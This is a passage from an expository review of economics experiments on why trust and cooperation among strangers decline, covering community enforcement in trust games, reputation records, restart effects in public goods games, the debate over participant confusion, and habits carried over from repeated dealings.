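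This makes sense as a form of learning. A friend's kindness is weak evidence of how strangers will behave, because friends have other reasons to be kind. This may also explain why Bohnet and Huck's trustors who had spent ten rounds with a reliable fixed partner weren't noticeably more willing to trust strangers afterwards. Perhaps they had stopped thinking of that partner as a stranger. The comparison is loose, since a fixed partner in a laboratory is still anonymous and hardly an insider in Yao and colleagues' sense.

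## Whether a group of strangers can sustain trust by itself

A trustor who stops trusting everyone after one betrayal mostly hurts strangers who did nothing wrong, but in principle this reaction could keep a whole group honest. If betrayed trustors refuse everyone, and the trustees they refuse then become dishonest too, distrust soon spreads until no stranger trusts the trustee who cheated first. A selfish trustee who expects this has a reason to repay, even if nobody keeps records or recognizes anyone.

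Michihiro Kandori worked out how a group of strangers can sustain cooperation by itself in the prisoner's dilemma in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). The game must have no known last round, because backward induction would otherwise rule out trust. Xie and Lee extended the idea to the trust game in *Social Norms and Trust among Strangers* (2012) and tested it in the laboratory with John Duffy.

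### How one betrayal spreads through six people

Duffy and colleagues put three trustors and three trustees in each group and paired them anew at random every round. A trustor who declines to trust earns 35 points and the trustee earns nothing. If the trustor trusts, the trustee can either keep all 100 points or return 45 and keep 55. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

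Suppose all six follow the same rule. They trust, or repay, until they let a partner down or a partner lets them down, and after that they never do either again. Refusing to trust also counts as letting a partner down.

Suppose trustee A cheats trustor 1. There is a one-in-three chance that they meet again in the next round, and then the distrust spreads no further that round. Otherwise trustor 1 refuses one of the other trustees, and A cheats one of the other trustors, so two trustors and two trustees have now stopped cooperating. The remaining trustor and trustee have a one-in-three chance of meeting each other in any round, and if they don't, they both stop cooperating too. Each step takes 1.5 rounds on average, so if the game goes on, the whole group has stopped cooperating about three rounds after the first betrayal.

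A trustee who always repays earns 55 points a round for an expected five rounds, or 275 in total. A trustee who always cheats earns 100 points in the first round and, allowing for the chance that the game ends, about 99 more from trustors whom the distrust hasn't reached yet. Even a completely selfish trustee therefore does better by repaying.

### What the threat needs to work

The threat deters cheating only if a betrayed trustor would rather stop trusting than trust the next stranger, even if she thinks only one of the three trustees is dishonest. With these payoffs she would, because trusting would earn her 45 points two times out of three and nothing otherwise, an average of 30, while declining earns 35. If declining earned only 25, she would keep trusting after a betrayal, and the threat would do little to deter cheating.

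The gain from cheating must also be neither too large nor too small. A trustee who keeps the money earns an extra 45 points. Duffy and colleagues calculate that a trustee who sets off the spread of distrust loses about 60 points in expected future earnings, so a trustee in a cooperative group repays. Once distrust has started to spread, repaying only slows it down, which is worth about 24 points, so the trustee cheats.

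The first of these conditions fails in large groups. If one trustee out of *n* is dishonest, the chance that a stranger repays is (*n* − 1)/*n*. A betrayed trustor stops trusting only if that chance is no higher than the break-even return rate, which here is 35/45, or about 78%. The chance is 67% with three trustees and 75% with four, but 80% with five, so a betrayed trustor in a group of ten people, five of them trustees, would keep trusting.

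By the same arithmetic, this kind of enforcement could work with at most three trustees even in a game with a break-even rate of 70%, like the one between buyers and sellers. With a hundred trustees, the break-even rate would have to be at least 99%, so a trustor would gain almost nothing from trusting even an honest stranger. Xie and Lee conclude that the threat supports trust in large groups only where trustors have almost nothing to gain from trusting.

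They also prove that a cleverer strategy for trustors doesn't help as long as trustees follow the rule. One might think that a trustor whom trustees have cheated five times would conclude that dishonesty is widespread. But the theory treats a first betrayal as an extremely rare mistake, and different people's mistakes as independent. It is then far more likely that she has met the same dishonest trustee five times than that several trustees made separate mistakes. So she keeps trusting, and the threat collapses. (Real trustors, who have no reason to think that dishonesty is so rare, might well reach the opposite conclusion.)

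Strangers can sustain cooperation more easily in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting always earns more in the current round, so punishing others brings an immediate gain. In the trust game, a trustor who refuses a probably honest stranger loses money. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) shows that in a similar game between buyers and sellers, the simple threat fails with more than two pairs, but a more elaborate version works if players are patient and the group isn't too small. In that version, cheated buyers keep buying until a fixed date, by which time they can assume that the cheating seller has cheated nearly everyone, and then they stop. Anonymous students would probably struggle to settle on the same date without talking to each other.

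Mistakes are another problem, because under the simple rule a single slip by one person ends cooperation for good. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed how to avoid this in the prisoner's dilemma. After each round, everyone sees the result of a random draw, and certain results mean that everyone goes back to cooperating. Cooperation can then survive small numbers of random mistakes.

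An amnesty helps less if some people always cheat. In *Lecture 16*, course notes on this theory, Pei (2023) points out that players who have come to believe there are many such people may have no reason to cooperate after an amnesty. This seems a serious limitation for trust games, where many trustees keep nearly everything even in a single round.

### Trust among strangers with and without a known end

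Duffy and colleagues recruited 108 students from two universities in Pittsburgh. Each group played several games, and players kept their roles during a game and drew new ones for the next. After each round, a student rolled a ten-sided die, and an 8 or 9 ended the game. Four other groups played eight games of exactly five rounds each, the average length of the games ended by the die.

In other versions, trustors saw either their current trustee's choice in the previous round or the trustee's full record in the same game, or they could buy the full record for 2 points (one cent).

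| What trustors could see | Trust rate | Return rate | Meetings with trust and repayment | Average points from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, no known end | 51% | 63% | 34% | 28 |
| Nothing, exactly five rounds | 54% | 58% | 38% | 26 |
| Trustee's last choice | 58% | 78% | 48% | 35 |
| Full record | 84% | 93% | 78% | 42 |
| Full record for 2 points | 74% | 85% | 65% | 38 |

*Averages across groups. A trustor who declined always earned 35 points. The last column leaves out the price of the record.*

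Without any information, trustors earned about 7 points less on average by trusting than by declining. A known end made no significant difference to trust or repayment. In the fairest comparison, among groups that started without information, the trust rate was 55% without a known end and 54% with one. Four groups with a known end are too few to detect a small difference, but the theory allows for a very large one.

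The threat that distrust would spread didn't produce full trust, partly because some distrust was present from the start. In the first round, 68% of trustors trusted and 65% of trustees repaid. If these choices were independent, all six people would have cooperated in only about one game in twelve.

People also didn't carry out the threat consistently. After a trustee betrayed them, trustors still trusted 42% of the time, although under the rule they should never trust again. After a trustor refused to trust them, trustees later repaid 67% of the time, about the same rate as in the first round. Bohnet and Huck likewise found that the amount of trust trustees had received made no significant difference to their honesty. Refusals therefore don't seem to make trustees dishonest, and if they don't, distrust can spread only through trustees who were already willing to cheat.

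### Short records, full records and records for sale

When Duffy and colleagues let trustors see a trustee's last choice, the effect depended on whether the group had first played without that information. In groups that had, trust rose from 49% to 70% and repayment from 61% to 85%. Groups that saw last choices from the start trusted only 47% of the time, and taking the information away made no significant difference. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people learn to use the information better after playing without it.

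In theory, a short record might work badly because a trustee who has cheated can profit from looking honest again. If someone trusts a trustee who cheated last time, keeping the money earns the trustee 100 points. Repaying earns 55 and makes the trustee look honest to the next trustor, whom they can then cheat for 100. With an 80% chance of another round, the expected total is 55 + 0.8 × 100 = 135. A recent repayment is therefore weak evidence of honesty. With a full record, a betrayal stays visible until the game ends, so a selfish trustee has to weigh 100 points once against 55 in every round.

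The full record raised trust and repayment whether groups had it first or second. Groups that began without information rose from 63% trust to 85% when they got the record. Groups that began with the record fell from 82% trust to 44% when they lost it, and their repayment rate fell from 94% to 56%.

That second drop contrasts with Kuwabara's result. People in Pittsburgh who had lost the record seem to have trusted strangers less than people who had never had it, though the difference was only marginally significant. Unlike Kuwabara's simulated agents, many of the real trustees in Pittsburgh stopped repaying, so the lasting benefit of reputation systems may depend on strangers continuing to behave well.

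When the record was for sale, trustors bought it only about a quarter of the time, and 17 of the 36 students never bought it. Yet trust was not significantly lower than when the record was free, and repayment was only marginally lower. In one group, trustors bought the record only once in 75 opportunities, and trustees still repaid 99% of the time.

Trustees didn't know who had bought their record, so the possibility of a check may have kept them honest. In theory, only some trustors should check, because trustees would cheat if nobody checked, and checking would waste money if all trustees were honest. In the most efficient equilibrium of this kind, trustors check 56% of the time and 94% of trustees repay. The actual figures were 24% and 88%, so people relied on the threat of a check more than the theory predicts.

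The record was for sale only at the end of a session, after the group had used it for free, so habit may explain some of this trust. Trust with repayment also differed between groups, averaging 80% in those that had just had the free record and 50% in those that had just played without one. Even so, the experiment suggests that a cheap record can do a lot to support trust even when few people look at it.

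### Prisoner's dilemmas with no known end

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma have had mixed results on whether strangers can enforce cooperation without records. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, gave groups of 14 students a 90% chance of another round after each one. Each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 30 cents and the other earned nothing. With these payoffs, the threat of defection spreading can sustain full cooperation in a group of this size.

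Students who changed partners every round and students who kept the same partner cooperated about equally often in the first round of the first game. After that, cooperation rose among fixed partners and fell toward zero among strangers. Strangers cooperated a little more at the start of each new game, but these recoveries shrank over time. Cooperation wasn't much higher in groups of six.

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found instead that cooperation among strangers was high and rose with experience, even when players knew nothing about each other's past. But their groups had only four players and a 95% chance of another round, so players could expect to meet the same few people many times. A lone defector also earned only 5 points more than the 25 points from mutual cooperation. Ghidoni and colleagues also found more cooperation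 in groups of four than in larger ones, so group size probably explains part of the difference.

A third experiment suggests that how fast defection spreads also matters. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, had populations of 12 people play a prisoner's dilemma in either pairs or groups of six, with new groups every round. People cooperated more in the larger groups. Defecting in a group of six triggers defection by five other people at once, so the consequences arrive sooner. Distrust spreads much more slowly in a trust game played in pairs.

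### Does trust fall because players see the end coming?

Trust may decline because players gradually understand that the game will end, reason backwards from the last round, and conclude that trusting is pointless. If so, trust should decline less when nobody knows which round is last.

Duffy and colleagues analyzed games without records or a known end that lasted at least five rounds. Trust with repayment occurred in 49% of meetings in the first round and fell slightly and unevenly over the next four, but the decline wasn't statistically significant. Trust also didn't fall significantly from one game to the next, although a group played 30 or more rounds without information. The individual games were too short to show whether trust would have declined over twenty or thirty uninterrupted rounds, as it did in other experiments. Each new game may also have given people a fresh start, as it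 did briefly among the strangers in the prisoner's dilemma.

Players trusted less in the last round when they knew it was the last. In the five-round games, the trust rate averaged 58% over the first four rounds and 54% over all five, so it was about 40% in the last round. Trust with repayment fell from 42% to about 22%. This looks like an endgame effect, but it doesn't show that players reasoned backwards from the last round to the first, since they trusted as much early on as players who didn't know when the game would end.

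Trust and cooperation can also fall a long way when players don't know which round will be the last, as they did among the randomly paired players of Rigdon and colleagues and the strangers of Duffy and Ochs. Players in such experiments know that the session will end eventually, but they have no particular last round from which to reason backwards.

A simple reaction to betrayal fits the trustors' behavior better. Once a trustee had betrayed them, trustors trusted less for the rest of the game, and this reaction was about as strong with a known end as without one. With a known end, refusing to trust can't be part of a threat that keeps selfish trustees honest, so these trustors probably refused because they now expected less of strangers or because they were annoyed.

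## Why giving declines in public goods games

Most direct tests of why cooperation fades used the public goods game rather than the trust game. In this game, several people decide at the same time how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among them, including those who put in nothing.

In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) put students into groups of five and gave each student 50 tokens per round. Players earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token they put in the pot earned half a cent for each of the five players. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver half a cent but earned the group 2.5 cents.

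If all five players contributed everything, each earned $1.25, compared with 50 cents if nobody contributed. But if four contributed everything and the fifth kept everything, the fifth earned $1.50 and the others $1.00. A player always earns more by keeping a token, whatever the others do. Economists call keeping tokens while sharing in what others contribute free riding. When everyone knows the number of rounds, backward induction predicts that selfish players contribute nothing from the start.

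*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) combines results from 237 public goods games with 17,940 participants. On average, people contributed 49% of their money in the first round, close to the 52% that trustors sent in the 1995 investment game. Contributions then fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round.

### How far the results apply to trust games

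A contributor, like a trustor, gives other people money that is then multiplied, and may get too little back. *The determinants of trust*, a six-country study in which the same people played both games, uses conditional cooperation in the public goods game as a proxy for reciprocity, because giving more when others give more is similar to rewarding them for their kindness.

A selfish trustor can earn more by trusting if enough trustees repay, but a selfish contributor to a public good always earns more in a single round by giving nothing, however generous the others are. So selfish trustors may stop trusting simply because they learn that strangers repay less often than they had hoped. Learning that others contribute less than expected wouldn't change what a selfish player who understood the payoffs gave in a single round. The decline in giving must therefore come from players who care about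 something besides their own money, who hope to influence later rounds, or who don't fully understand the game.

Contributors all move at once, so they can respond only to what they expect others to do, whereas a trustee knows what the trustor has done before deciding. A contributor who is angry at one free rider also cannot single that person out and can only give less to all four of the others. Contributors usually see the group's total even when they gave nothing, but trustors learn nothing about a trustee they refuse to trust.

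### The surprise restart

Andreoni wanted to know whether contributions decline because players learn that free riding pays or because they play strategically. A strategic player might contribute early to encourage the others, then stop as the end approaches. That makes sense only if the group stays together, so he compared 30 partners, who stayed in the same group, with 40 strangers, whom the computer regrouped every round. Everyone knew there would be ten rounds.

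| | Partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution in round 1 (out of 50) | 24.1 | 25.4 |
| Round 5 | 18.4 | 23.1 |
| Round 8 | 11.2 | 19.7 |
| Round 10 | 5.8 | 12.2 |
| Players who contributed nothing in round 1 | 17% | 15% |
| Players who contributed nothing in round 10 | 70% | 43% |

Strangers gave more than partners in every round, the opposite of what the strategic explanation predicts. The last round is also hard to explain by learning. Both groups had played equally often and neither had future rounds to consider, yet strangers gave twice as much. Andreoni doubted that partners could have learned so much faster.

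In the second of his two runs, Andreoni told the players after round ten that they had finished ahead of schedule and would play ten more rounds. He stopped after three because he couldn't afford to pay for more. The 15 partners went back to giving almost exactly what they had given in round 1, and six of them gave the same number of tokens. Average contributions stayed near that level for the next two rounds.

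This restart effect is evidence against learning as the only cause of the decline. If contributions had fallen only because players had learned that they earn more by keeping their tokens, contributions should have stayed low in round 11, because people don't forget what they have learned when an experimenter announces a new set of rounds.

Andreoni suggested that the learning explanation might still hold if players had learned that free riding earns more in a single round, but not how to reason backwards from the last one. Such players could keep everything in round 10 and still see a point in contributing in round 11, with nine rounds to go. But he thought more experience was unlikely to stop contributions from recovering in this way. In an experiment by Selten and Stoecker, pairs played 25 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds each, with a new partner for each game, and players still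 went back to cooperating at the start of the last games.

The restart is much weaker evidence against learning among strangers. Their average contribution rose from 9.9 tokens in round 10 to 14.5 in round 11, but fell to 5.3 by round 13. Andreoni concluded that strangers had mostly treated the restart as a continuation of the earlier rounds, which is what the learning explanation predicts. Cooperation among strangers in Duffy and Ochs's prisoner's dilemma experiments also recovered only briefly. So the best-known evidence against learning comes mainly from people who knew they would stay together.

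### Later comparisons of partners and strangers

Croson repeated Andreoni's experiment with groups of four in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996) and found that partners gave more than strangers in the first ten rounds. As in the original, the restart affected partners far more than strangers. Croson's results don't fit simple learning either, but unlike Andreoni's they are compatible with strategic play.

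Andreoni and Croson later listed 13 comparisons of the two matching rules. Strangers gave more in four, partners gave more in five, and four showed no difference. They think the best explanation comes from an experiment by Palfrey and Prisbrey, who varied each player's private cost of contributing and estimated how much people enjoyed giving. Partners and strangers enjoyed it equally, but strangers' choices were more erratic. If changing groups mainly makes choices more erratic, it isn't surprising that results differ on which group gives more.

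This differs clearly from the trust game, where fixed pairs trusted far more than strangers in experiments by Bolton and colleagues and by Bohnet and Huck. A trustor with a fixed partner can reward or abandon that one person, but a member of a fixed group of five can't single anyone out in this way, and one free rider is enough to undermine the group's cooperation.

Experiments with strangers also differ in how often the strangers meet again. Ghidoni and colleagues found more cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four than in larger groups. They also examined 23 public goods treatments with changing groups, covering 923 participants. For each treatment, they calculated the chance that a given member of a player's current group would also be in that player's next group. In Andreoni's sessions, for example, each player's next group included 4 of the 19 other participants, so the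 chance was 21%.

In treatments where players had more than a 20% chance of meeting again, they contributed about 14 percentage points more of their money over the whole game than in the other treatments, after adjusting for how much the pot paid. The difference in the first round was about 9 points and only weakly significant. The treatments come from different laboratories' experiments, so other differences between them could explain some of the gap, but the prisoner's dilemma result shows a similar pattern. Some of the early generosity between strangers is probably an attempt to influence people they may meet again.

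The hope of influencing other players can't fully explain the difference between treatments, because the difference persisted into the last round, when there was no one left to influence.

### People who match others, but not fully

Andreoni's restart experiment left open why contributions fall, if learning and strategy are not the cause. One of his suggestions was that players who do worse than they expected cut their contributions. This would disappoint players who had not cut theirs, leading them to do the same. Giving would keep falling even though nobody had set out to free ride.

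In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) argue that most people are conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give more. They also argue that these people give a little less than they expect others to give.

They tested it with 140 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member. In one part of the experiment, the students filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. The computer then picked one member of each group and used that member's table to set their contribution, based on what the other three had contributed. Because any student's table could be picked, free riders had a reason to enter zeros throughout and conditional cooperators had a reason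 to enter rising numbers.

| Type | Contribution as others give more | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | Rises | 55% |
| Free riders | Always zero | 23% |
| "Triangle contributors" | Rises, then falls | 12% |
| Others | No clear pattern | 10% |

In another part, the same students played ten rounds in randomly changing groups and predicted what the others would contribute, earning a little extra for accuracy. Half of the sessions started with the ten rounds and half with the table. The order didn't significantly affect the tables, so playing ten rounds didn't turn conditional cooperators into free riders.

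Suppose that all four members of a group follow the average table, contributing about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token they expect the others to give on average, and that they expect the others to repeat what they gave in the last round. If they start at 8 tokens, they contribute 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9, and settle at about 1.7. Contributions fall even though no one in the group is a free rider. If they matched each other perfectly, they would stay at 8.

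Contributions in Zurich fell more slowly, from about 8 tokens to about 2 over the ten rounds. After each round, the students' new prediction was roughly a weighted average of their previous prediction (weight 0.57) and what they had just seen (0.42). They also gave somewhat more than their own tables implied, especially in the first five rounds.

Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions. With the students' real tables and way of forming expectations, the simulated decline closely followed the observed one. When they replaced the students with perfect matchers who formed expectations the same way, contributions stayed level. So expectations fell because contributions did, not on their own. When they gave everyone the same average table, contributions fell almost as much until the last rounds, when they levelled off. So free riders seem to speed up the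 decline more than cause it.

The simulation fits the ten rounds closely partly because Fischbacher and Gächter used those same rounds to estimate how the students combined their tables and expectations. Its more informative result is that giving would not have declined if the students had perfectly matched others' contributions.

The amounts sent in a trust game could decline similarly even if trustees' behavior didn't change. In the 1995 investment game, trustees returned about 90 cents for each dollar sent. If trustors sent each new stranger only as much as the last one had returned, and trustees kept returning the same share, the average amount sent would fall from $5.16 in the first round to about $2.06 in the tenth. This rule is hypothetical, but people do let one stranger's conduct affect how they treat the next. In a prisoner's dilemma run by Ghidoni and colleagues, players who had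 just met a cooperator were roughly ten percentage points more likely to cooperate, even under the turnpike schedule, where the next partner had no connection to the last.

### People who learn what pays

Burton-Chellew and West think that most players are selfish but start out confused. On this view, people contribute because they are unsure what the game rewards, and contribute less as they see how contributing affects their earnings. The researchers call this payoff-based learning.

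A player can learn in this way only if their own choices have a visible effect on their earnings. In a large group, what the others contribute can swamp that effect. Burton-Chellew and West measure a player's influence as the share of the possible range of earnings that depends on the player's own choice. With *N* players and a return of *r* to each of them for every token in the pot, it is

influence = (1 − *r*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(*N* − 1)]

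A player loses 1 − *r* by contributing everything, and the others can add at most *r*(*N* − 1) to that player's payoff. In a group of three with a return of 0.4, influence is 43%. It falls to 12% in a group of 12 with the same return, and to 11% in a group of three with a return of 0.8.

To see how purely confused people would behave, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 participants in Oxford play a public goods game without knowing it. They could put up to 20 coins per round into a "black box", which returned some coins according to a formula that seemed to include an element of chance. The seemingly random part was really the other participants' contributions. At most five people guessed that the experiment involved others.

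In the groups with 43% influence, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds, much as they do in an ordinary public goods game. In the groups with 11% or 12% influence, people were still contributing just over half of their coins at the end. Trial and error can therefore produce the usual decline without any feelings about other people, as long as the results of people's choices are clear enough to learn from.

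The same measure predicted the speed of decline across the 237 published games. Contributions fell faster in smaller groups and when the pot paid less. The measure fitted the data better than several explanations Burton-Chellew and West tested in which kind players give up faster when contributing does less good. These tests assume the same mix of kind and selfish players in every game, which may be wrong if people are more willing to match others when contributing helps more. However, *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) reports that raising the return didn't significantly raise contributions in games played once.

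A further check comes from games in which each token in the pot pays its contributor more than a token kept, so neither selfish nor generous players have a reason to hold back. In ten such games, the 255 players started by contributing only 66% of their tokens on average, which confusion can explain but generosity can't.

### Seeing one's own earnings or other people's choices

In most public goods games, players see both what they earned and what the others contributed, so it is hard to tell which they react to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two. They put 616 participants in Lausanne into groups of four for nine rounds, with the same payoffs as in the Zurich experiment. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% in groups that saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups that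 saw only what the others contributed.

| What players saw after each round | Average fall per round |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 point |
| Others' contributions | 1.9 points |
| Own earnings | 3.6 points |
| Both | About 3.4 points |

The difference between seeing nothing and seeing others' contributions wasn't statistically significant. The decline was significantly faster when players also saw their own earnings, although anyone who understood the game could have calculated them. This is hard to explain if contributions fall only because conditional cooperators are disappointed in each other. Seeing earnings may also make people think more about money, which would speed up the decline even if everyone understood the game.

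The participants also played one round with computers that contributed at random before the nine rounds with people, and another afterwards. They knew that no person would gain from their contributions to these rounds. Even so, 82% contributed something in the first computer round, and the average contribution was 41%. In the second, the average was between 27% and 35%, depending on what they had seen.

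Those figures show a lot of confusion, but learning alone does not easily explain them. Groups that saw their earnings were giving other people less than 20% by the ninth round, yet the average gift to computers right afterwards was at least 27%. Someone who has learned that contributing loses money has no reason to give a computer more than a person. Part of the decline may therefore have been a response to the other people in the group, or the change of task may have caused a small restart effect.

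When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked players about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, 28% to avoid unequal outcomes, 12% to help the group and 6% to beat the others. This fits the view that players start to free ride as they come to understand the game, although they answered after the game, when many had already stopped contributing.

Their groups stayed together, so the experiment doesn't show how strangers would react to the same information. Andreoni's 1995 experiment did use strangers. He paid some players according to how their earnings ranked against everyone else's, so that contributing could only hurt them. Andreoni and Croson report that the remaining contributions implied that confusion caused at least a third of cooperation and a taste for cooperating caused at least 43%. Many players seemed to understand that free riding would earn them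 more well before they started doing it. They first tried to get others to cooperate, and gave up when that failed.

In a trust game, learning what pays is almost the same as learning how strangers behave. A betrayed trustor earns less and meets an untrustworthy person at the same moment, so experimenters can't separate the two kinds of learning by hiding either the earnings or the partner's behavior. Kuwabara found that trust stayed level when every agent did good work, but this doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because hiring those agents was both kind and profitable. Payoff-based learning does predict that trustors will change more than trustees, since a trustee can see at once that keeping the money pays. Bohnet and Huck found that pattern, though the sellers in the market that Bolton and colleagues ran also became less honest.

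### Recent arguments about confusion

Fischbacher and Gächter didn't let anyone start until everyone in the session had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs, and considered it safe to assume that the players understood the game. Burton-Chellew and Guérin used the same questions, but showed participants the answers after two failed attempts. They later asked whether someone who wants to maximize their earnings in a single round should take the others' contributions into account, and only 25% correctly answered no.

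In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang and colleagues tested whether a stricter quiz would remove confusion about the game. Participants couldn't continue until they had answered correctly, and afterwards only 2.5% in one study and 4% in another misunderstood the game by the researchers' measure.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) call this interpretation misleading in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. In the second study, 74% of those who had passed the quiz still got the older question about maximizing earnings wrong. Contributions also followed an increasing pattern when the other group members were computers, which concern for other people cannot explain.

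Both results can be right if people can calculate what a given set of contributions would earn without noticing that keeping everything always earns them the most. Some people who understand the payoffs may also get the older question wrong because they overlook the condition that the player only wants money. Asking people whether they understood is even less reliable, since confused people may not know it. In the 2024 study of one-time games, only 2.8% said they hadn't fully understood, and leaving them out didn't change the results.

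Experiments with computer players matter most for interpreting the tables that Fischbacher and Gächter used to identify conditional cooperators. Katuščák and Miklánek (2025) note in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation* that researchers have often replicated the original finding that about half of people are conditional cooperators. But a 2016 experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues found the same pattern whether people played with humans or with computers. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* uses a new test of whether people fail to act on their own preferences, and concludes that such confusion can't explain how people contribute.

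If many people enter higher contributions when a computer gives more, the 55% figure from Zurich probably overstates how many care about matching other people, though some may still care. The contribution tables are more useful for predicting how people will behave than for explaining why.

The restart effect has also become less decisive as evidence. Later experimenters reproduced it with people who knew that their group members were computers imitating human decisions, and found that it disappeared when players couldn't influence what their group members did. Confusion and the hope of influencing group members could therefore explain much of what Andreoni saw among partners.

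### Five years of restarts in Sierra Leone

Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, found a restart effect outside the laboratory. They studied 7,108 people in Sierra Leone who had borrowed in groups, usually of five. If a group didn't repay in full, every member lost access to future loans, so each had an incentive to pay a little less than their share and let the others cover the rest. Groups that repaid could borrow again, usually with the same members.

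Among groups that later took another loan, the share of the monthly payment that arrived on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month. It rose by 4.2 points when a new loan began, then fell again, faster with each new loan. The pattern also held among groups that completed five loans, so it didn't come from weak groups dropping out.

Sabin and colleagues argue that learning can't explain this, because borrowers who had already repaid several loans knew how the system worked. Strategic play is also unlikely, since there was no fixed last loan. In 73 interviews, borrowers and staff described people becoming "relaxed" or "tired of paying". The researchers conclude that the motivation to cooperate wears off and that a fresh start restores it.

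The setting differs greatly from a game between strangers. The borrowers chose each other, and staff reminded them of their responsibilities before each new loan, so the rebound may be due as much to the reminder as to the restart. Paying could also be in a borrower's own interest if the group would otherwise fall just short, whereas contributing in a standard public goods game never is.

Declining motivation could still explain why Bohnet and Huck's trustors became less trusting even when their experience with trustees stayed the same. But Kuwabara's trustors showed no such decline, so trusting strangers seems to be much less tiring when the strangers repay.

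## Habits brought from repeated dealings

Someone playing a trust game for the first time has spent years dealing with friends, colleagues and shopkeepers whom they meet repeatedly. With such people, it is usually in their interest to trust and to repay trust. If participants bring these habits into the laboratory, they will start out sending and returning money even though no later meeting can reward them for it. They will then drop the habits as they learn over the rounds that these are unprofitable. This would explain both the generous start and the decline.

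The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues call their version of this idea the social heuristics hypothesis (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). They propose that people learn whatever behavior usually benefits them in daily life and follow it by default. If people stop to think, they may notice that the present situation is different and do what benefits them there instead.

### Creating habits in the laboratory

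Researchers can't randomly assign people to different upbringings, so Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tried to create habits in about twenty minutes. They had 96 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each player earned 4 units if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. After each round, the pair either played again or split up and moved on to new partners.

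In half of the sessions, the chance of another round with the same partner was 7/8 and a lone defector earned 5 units. Defecting against a partner who would then never cooperate again gained 1 unit but lost 3 in each later round, or 21 on average. In the other sessions, the chance was 1/8 and a lone defector earned 6. Defecting then gained 2 units and lost about 0.4 on average, so cooperation could not be profitable. Participants played just over 50 rounds in both kinds of session, and cooperated 71% of the time when games were long and 15% when they were short.

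Everyone then played four one-shot games with strangers from the same session, without learning any results between games. One was a trust game in which both players had 50 units. The trustor could send all 50 or nothing. If the trustor sent them, they were tripled to 150, and the trustee could return any part of that amount. Participants made decisions in both roles, and at the end the computer drew one game to determine their pay.

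| Decision | After short games, where defecting paid | After long games, where cooperating paid |
|---|---|---|
| Trustors who sent their money | 46% | 55% |
| Share of the tripled money that trustees returned | 22% | 34% |
| Share given away in a dictator game | 10% | 23% |
| Share contributed to a public good | 26% | 40% |
| Share offered in an ultimatum game | 35% | 38% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one among trustors. This makes it harder to use the results to explain the decline of trust, because trustors are the players whose behavior changes most clearly over the rounds. But with 96 people making a yes-or-no choice, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of nine points.

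Trustors who came from the long games expected more back. The article's text gives average expectations of 48 units for them and 33 for the others, both below the 50 that a trustor needed to break even. But the appendix gives nearly the same numbers as percentages of the 150 units, which would make them about 73 and 50 units. If the figures are units, expectations were close to what trustees actually returned, and many trustors sent money while expecting a loss. If they are percentages, most of the trust after the long games would look like a reasonable bet, though trustees returned less than expected.

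The change in trustees is easier to interpret. Their decision counted only if the trustor had sent the money, so they did not need to guess what the other player would do. Still, trustees who had met many defectors might have thought less of everyone in the room and felt less inclined to be kind to them. To test this, Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version in which 237 Americans finished by playing a dictator game. The dictators knew that the recipients had not played in the earlier games. Those who had played against cooperative partners gave 27% of their money, and those who had played against defectors gave 17%.

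Peysakhovich and Rand infer that the earlier games changed people's beliefs and also their preferences, or at least their sense of what is appropriate. In a second laboratory experiment, people who had played the long games paid more to punish selfish behavior toward someone else. *From good institutions to good norms* found only part of this pattern. A public goods game with central punishment made participants more generous in a later dictator game but had no significant direct effect on their willingness to punish.

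The experiment has no group that skipped the repeated games, so it can't show whether the long games made people kinder than usual or the short ones made them meaner. The second possibility matters more for the decline of trust. Pairs in the short games played only 1.14 rounds together on average, which is close to stranger matching, so if those games reduced people's usual generosity, a long series of one-shot trust games might do the same. It also isn't clear how long such habits last. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two experiments in which players moved from games where cooperation could pay to games where it couldn't. In the later games, cooperation fell quickly from its starting level.

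That pattern fits the habit explanation, but other experiments fit it less well. Peysakhovich and Rand list several conflicting results, including those of Bohnet and Huck, who found that playing with fixed partners created at most a weak habit.

### Are quick decisions more generous?

If cooperation is a habit that careful thought corrects, people should cooperate more when they decide without thinking. This prediction applies to behavior that can't earn a person money in the present situation, such as contributing to a one-shot public good or repaying a stranger. It applies less clearly to trustors, who can earn money by trusting if enough trustees repay.

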